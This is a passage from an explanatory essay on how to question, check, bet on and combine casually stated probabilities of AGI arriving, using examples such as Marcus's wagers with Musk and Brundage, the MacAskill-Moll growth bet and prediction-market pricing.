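Other disagreements are about how numbers affect the people who hear them. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he had little confidence in his answer and thought the habit of asking for such figures makes them seem more important than they are. Listeners may also draw opposite conclusions from the same figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times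 higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

Forecasts can influence the event they describe. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, but chipmakers then adopted it as a target.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments to test whether precise probabilities mislead national security professionals. Those given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those given them in words, and more willing to gather information first. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones.

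No experiment can decide what justification a government owes to people whose freedom it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor think it must offer an explanation that the public can examine, and "about 10 percent" does not explain anything. Alexander agrees that a probability is not an argument. He compares quoting an AI researcher's probability to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. People learn from such a statement that someone well informed has reasons for a belief, but they have to read that person's work to find out the reasons.

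## How should a casually stated probability be checked and used?

Suppose a knowledgeable friend says in December 2026, "I'd put AGI at 0.1." A short conversation can turn this remark into a checkable forecast. The listener should ask which event the friend means, by what date, under what conditions and based on what evidence. They should also ask when the friend last revised the figure and what the friend gains by saying it.

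### Questioning the friend

The event and the date should be checked first because they can change the meaning of the number most. Adamczewski tabulates the individual answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. About 85 percent of the researchers asked about full automation of labor within ten years gave it a 10 percent chance or less. About 85 percent of those asked about high-level machine intelligence within 40 years gave it a 10 percent chance or more. An estimate of 0.1 is therefore near the high end of the answers to the first question and near the low end of the answers to the second.

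Next come the conditions. Suppose the friend's 0.1 assumes that no government slows AI down. The friend sees a 30 percent chance that one will, and would then give AGI only 2 percent. The overall probability is:

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076

When asked for evidence, the friend might mention a price on a prediction market, which is weaker evidence about the deadline than it seems. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied 208 geopolitical events on the exchange Polymarket. One day before the first reports, prices correctly predicted only 56 percent of the events, but they predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in the study. Central banks announce their meeting dates in advance, but nobody can schedule AGI. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, so a price for "AGI by 2030" is probably better evidence about whether AGI will arrive than about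 when.

An old figure can be too high or too low. Suppose the friend settled on 10 percent by the end of 2030 three years ago and has not thought about it since. Three of the seven years have passed without AGI, so if the yearly chance is constant, the figure falls to about 6 percent. But Todd found that AI has also improved faster than most forecasters expected. If that progress is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, the figure rises to about 16 percent.

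It also helps to check what the friend predicted before. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, about 20 months later. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, 16 months later. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the old prediction with a new date. The two claims are not identical, but the expected wait shortened by only about four months in the 28 months between them.

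Marcus also argues that Musk's forecasts always err in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. A friend's stake is usually smaller, perhaps a job at an AI company or a reputation as a sceptic. Knowing about that stake is a reason to give more weight to evidence the listener can check than to the friend's confidence, though it isn't enough to work out how far to adjust the number.

Two sets of answers show how far apart the meanings of 0.1 can be:

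| Question | Bold answers | Sceptical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | A product that outperforms most professionals in every desk job | A system that can do the mental tasks a typical person can |
| By when? | The end of 2027 | The end of 2050 |
| On what conditions? | None, so the figure allows for war and regulation | Nobody slows AI down |
| From what evidence? | METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | Decades of failed predictions |
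| When last revised? | Last week | 2021 |
| What does the friend gain? | Attention, if the forecast comes true | The approval of sceptical colleagues |

The bold answers imply a yearly chance of about 9 percent and the sceptical answers about 0.4 percent, roughly 20 times lower. The real gap is wider, because the bold answers concern a harder event and the sceptical ones assume favourable conditions. The AI Futures forecasters were bolder still, giving an even more capable system at least a 35 percent chance before 2028, provided that nobody slows AI down.

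### Checking that the numbers fit together

The chance of AGI by 2030 cannot exceed the chance by 2035. If the friend says 10 percent for 2030 and 8 percent for 2035, at least one number is wrong. Giving 10 percent for both is consistent, but it means that AGI has no chance of arriving between 2031 and 2035. If the friend says 10 and 30 percent, the listener can work out the chance of AGI in those five years if it has not arrived by the end of 2030:

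(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.22

If 22 percent sounds wrong to the friend, one of the original numbers has to change.

Traders can profit from this kind of mistake. *Will we get AGI before 2029*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, is one of a series that uses the same criteria for successive years. Suppose "yes" costs 12 cents for AGI before 2030 but only 10 cents for AGI before 2031. A trader could buy "yes" for 2031 at 10 cents and "no" for 2030 at 88 cents. The pair costs 98 cents and pays at least a dollar, no matter when or whether AGI arrives.

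The probabilities that AGI will and won't arrive by a given date must sum to 1. If a friend puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 0.1, the listener could ask later in the conversation how likely the world is to reach that date without AGI. If the friend says 75 percent, the two figures sum to 0.85. The missing 0.15 may be cases in which people would disagree about whether a system qualified as AGI, and the friend would then need a clearer definition. Scaling the figures up to 0.12 and 0.88 would make them sum to 1 but hide this problem.

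Numbers that pass this test can still be poor estimates. On Polymarket, a "yes" and a "no" contract together pay exactly one dollar. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents and "yes" about 4 cents. The prices summed to a dollar, but they did not mean that traders saw a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming, because a buyer of "no" had to lock up money for most of a year to earn about 4.2 percent.

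A bet gives a third test. Someone who believes 0.1 should be willing to take either side at odds of 1 to 9, staking $10 on AGI to win $90 or staking $90 against it to win $10. The expected gain is zero both ways:

- on AGI: 0.1 × $90 − 0.9 × $10 = $0
- against AGI: 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $90 = $0

If the friend would bet against AGI but not on it, their real probability is probably below 0.1. The listener can then suggest odds of 1 to 19, a probability of 0.05, and keep adjusting them until the friend has no preference between the two sides. This works best as a thought experiment, because real bets depend on more than belief.

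### The wager offered to Musk in 2022

At the end of May 2022, Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that he was wrong. Musk would win if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of these five things:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
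- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, then matched the stake, and others soon raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website beside an earlier one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*).

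Musk did not reply in the first week, and Marcus's post, which he updated with a clarification in June 2024, mentions no later reply. The wager therefore remains an offer, and the year in which it would be decided has not yet come.

The bet offered to Musk had no stated odds, which suggests equal stakes. By accepting, he would have shown only that he gave the criteria more than a 50 percent chance of being met. Someone who gave them a 10 percent chance and someone who gave them 45 should both have taken Marcus's side. We can infer even less from Musk's silence, since Wadhwa and Marcus called the sum "chump change" for him.

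The criteria are also easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five before 2030. A year later, forecasters on the site's main AGI question gave only a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029. Marcus's clarification made his terms somewhat harder to meet by requiring a single system to do all three things.

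The last task shows why a bet also needs a judge. Willison (2026) reports that by the start of August 2026, OpenAI had used AI to solve ten long-standing problems and had published the proofs with versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But these were new proofs that the company had chosen, while Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs from the literature. His offer left the two sides to settle ground rules such as which proofs would count.

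Marcus later offered Musk terms that were much harder for AI to meet. After Musk's prediction in April 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than any one human, Marcus proposed a bet of $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise it to $10 million (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). To win, the two men would have needed to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not (Marcus, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*). Suppose they had tested 100 tasks, and AI had a 99 percent chance of managing each one independently. It would have passed them all only 37 percent of the time:

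0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

These terms followed from Musk's own claim, but estimating the probability for this bet would teach us little about AGI as other people define it. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million over the prediction for 2027, and says Musk answered neither offer.

### Why bets measure belief poorly

Even when both sides accept a bet, the odds reveal only a limit on what each believes. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage breaks even at:

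20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

If the person betting against Marcus cares only about the money, he must think AI is at least 91 percent likely to succeed. Marcus only has to think success is less likely than that, so his own estimate could be 5 percent or 85 percent. In September 2026, Marcus judged that AI had done approximately none of the ten tasks, but a panel of judges will decide the result.

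*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) is an unusually careful agreement. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound after a recession doesn't count. The terms also specify the official data series, count only humans in the population, adjust the stakes for inflation and set out how to settle a close call.

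The bettors describe the odds as implying a 20 percent chance of explosive growth. That is correct if a dollar is worth the same to them in either outcome, but people in an economy growing at 15 percent a year would probably be much richer and need the money less. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners in that case, they would break even at:

1 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The friend has the same problem with a bet at 1 to 9. If AGI would halve the value of a dollar to the friend, betting on it makes sense only at a probability above 18 percent. A friend who sincerely believes 0.1 would refuse the bet, and the listener might wrongly conclude that the friend's real estimate was lower.

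*Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) argues that betting prices usually differ from probabilities, because investors dislike risk and consider how each bet fits with their other assets. A bet on whether the number of sunspots will be odd or even is unrelated to anyone's other assets, but AGI could change the value of almost everything the bettor owns.

Long waits also pull prices towards 50 percent, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites an earlier study of 1,787 real markets that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, enough to raise the price of a 10 percent chance to between 15 and 21 cents. In the paper's own simulation, language models traded on events whose true probabilities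 Maresca knew, and a two-year wait added an error of only 0.72 points. Paying interest on the stakes removed about 83 percent of the wait's effect on accuracy. Language models may trade more rationally than people do, so the effect in real markets could be larger.

MacAskill and Moll avoided tying up money by relying on honour and reputation, but each side must then trust the other to pay years later. Bets on human extinction are even harder, because a pessimist can benefit only from money received beforehand. Such a bet works like a loan, so its terms depend on interest rates and collateral as well as on belief. One participant in a discussion of such a bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest.

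### Combining several figures

If another friend says 0.3, the listener should check that both figures describe the same event, date and conditions before combining them. If the 0.3 is for the end of 2040 and the 0.1 is for the end of 2030, the friends may not disagree. At a constant yearly rate, a 30 percent chance over 14 years implies about a 10 percent chance over the first four.

If the figures do describe the same forecast, their ordinary average is 0.2. The geometric mean of the odds gives a slightly lower probability:

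√(0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.218, or a probability of 0.218/1.218 ≈ 0.18

The choice of method matters little here but much more for extreme figures, as with the survey averages. A commenter on the post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Combining even 1 in 10,000 with a friend's 0.1 for the same date gives 5 percent by the ordinary average and 0.3 percent by the geometric mean. The 10% in the post's title is an upper limit, so it shouldn't be averaged as an estimate.

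Agreement between people means much more if they have separate evidence. Suppose two friends both started at 0.1 and both now say 0.3. Each has seen evidence that multiplied their odds by about 3.9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knows both should multiply the starting odds twice:

0.111 × 3.86² ≈ 1.65, or a probability of about 62%

If both friends read the same METR report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, so the answer stays at 0.3. Counting the report twice would double the probability.

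Repetition also distorts a simple average. If ten colleagues repeat a 0.3 they heard on the same podcast and one person independently says 0.1, the average is 0.28, but counting the podcast once gives 0.2. The listener should ask each person where their number came from. Markets can share a source too. The markets in the Manifold series take their outcomes from one base question about the year of AGI, so consistent prices across the series are not independent confirmation.

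### When precision matters

The 15 percent threshold for the programme in the previous section comes from a general rule. If a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if AGI arrived by a certain date, it is worth taking when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

For example, a self-employed accountant might be able to protect $100,000 of income against the arrival of AGI by 2030. The decision depends on the price of the precaution:

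| Chance of AGI by 2030 | Expected loss averted | Precaution costs $1,000 (*C*/*L* = 0.01) | Precaution costs $15,000 (*C*/*L* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $5,000 | Take it | Do not take it |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | Take it | Do not take it |
| 0.2 | $20,000 | Take it | Take it |

At $1,000, all three estimates lead to the same decision, and the accountant has no reason to investigate further unless the true figure might be below 0.01. At $15,000, estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 lead to different decisions. Choosing wrongly would cost $5,000 on average in either case, so a better estimate is worth at most $5,000. The combined estimates of 0.18 and 0.2 are both above the threshold of 0.15, so the accountant doesn't have to choose between the two averages.

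The loss in the formula should include only what the precaution would prevent. If the precaution would protect half of the income, the thresholds double to 0.02 and 0.3, and an estimate of 0.2 no longer justifies spending $15,000. If the loss would ruin the accountant, it might still be reasonable to pay more than the formula's limit, as people do for insurance.

The probability must also be for the event that causes the loss. The accountant could lose clients to software that falls far short of AGI, and the chance of that may be much higher than the friend's 0.1.

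### Saying it better

Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85 percent chance that a leading AI system would score over 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Anyone can check this forecast because it specifies the test, the score and the date. AGI takes longer to describe, but the friend can still give a forecast, a range and a reason in two sentences: "I think there's about a 10 percent chance, and probably between 5 and 20, that by the end of 2030 someone will be selling an AI system that can do nearly all the work of any desk job as well as a strong professional. I chose that number because AI is already speeding up AI research but hasn't yet shown that it can run months-long projects alone."
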